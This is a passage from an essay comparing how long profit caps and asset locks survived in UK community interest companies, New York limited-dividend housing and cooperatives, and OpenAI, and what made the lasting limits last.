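Comparisons within a program are more informative than the overall pattern, because they hold the country, the period and most of the law constant. In community interest companies (CICs), the aggregate cap outlasted the per-share cap. In housing, cooperatives stayed in a program that landlords left. But these comparisons might not apply to AI, because most CICs are tiny and no landlord had trillions of dollars at stake.

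### What lasting limits share

The limits that lasted left investors little to gain by ending them. The British government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, updated in April 2025, explains that a community interest company (CIC) can only dissolve or become a charity, and can never become an ordinary company. If it dissolves, shareholders get back what they put in plus any unpaid dividends, and the rest goes to another body with an asset lock. A CIC also cannot buy back its shares for more than it received for them. The Community Shares Handbook's *Asset lock provisions* says the lock is meant to prevent members from making speculative gains when an organization dissolves, sells its assets or converts. New York's 1957 law worked in much the same way, though it allowed owners to leave.

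An exit date, by contrast, gives investors a reason to wait and, as the date approaches, to prepare. Even a permanent limit depends on officials to enforce it. The law gave Limited Dividend housing companies formed before 1962 no right to leave, but the state housing agency let some leave despite what the New York City Comptroller called an "apparent lack of statutory authority". Nobody challenged this until the tenants of Knickerbocker Village, a 1934 development, fought their landlord's attempt to leave.

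This suggests that a veto works best when it is held by people who would lose from the change. The residents of a cooperative can refuse to leave, and the result affects them directly, whereas an official whose consent is required may have other priorities, such as attracting investment or collecting taxes.

The per-share cap was set by statute and still ended, but its legal status made the change slow and public. Sixteen months passed between the start of the consultation and the end of the cap, and anyone could read the arguments on both sides. By contrast, the public learned from the press that OpenAI's caps would rise.

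A law also needs someone to enforce it. The CIC regulator received 36 complaints about more than 37,000 companies in 2024–25 and opened no formal investigations. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, points out that earlier annual reports record none either, and doubts that the public knows the regulator exists. So although the asset lock has survived for two decades, nobody can be sure how many CICs obey it.

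The last feature is ownership by the beneficiaries from the start. About 10% of CICs in 2013 had shares that could pay dividends only to charities and other bodies with an asset lock. Those dividends are uncapped because none go to private shareholders, who might ask for better terms. Mitchell-Lama cooperatives also gave residents ownership from the start, but residents could profit by leaving the program, and a charity with an asset lock could not profit in the same way. However, these CICs cannot pay dividends to private investors, so they have to rely on loans, grants and their own income. That may be enough for a community café, but it would not have paid for OpenAI's data centers.
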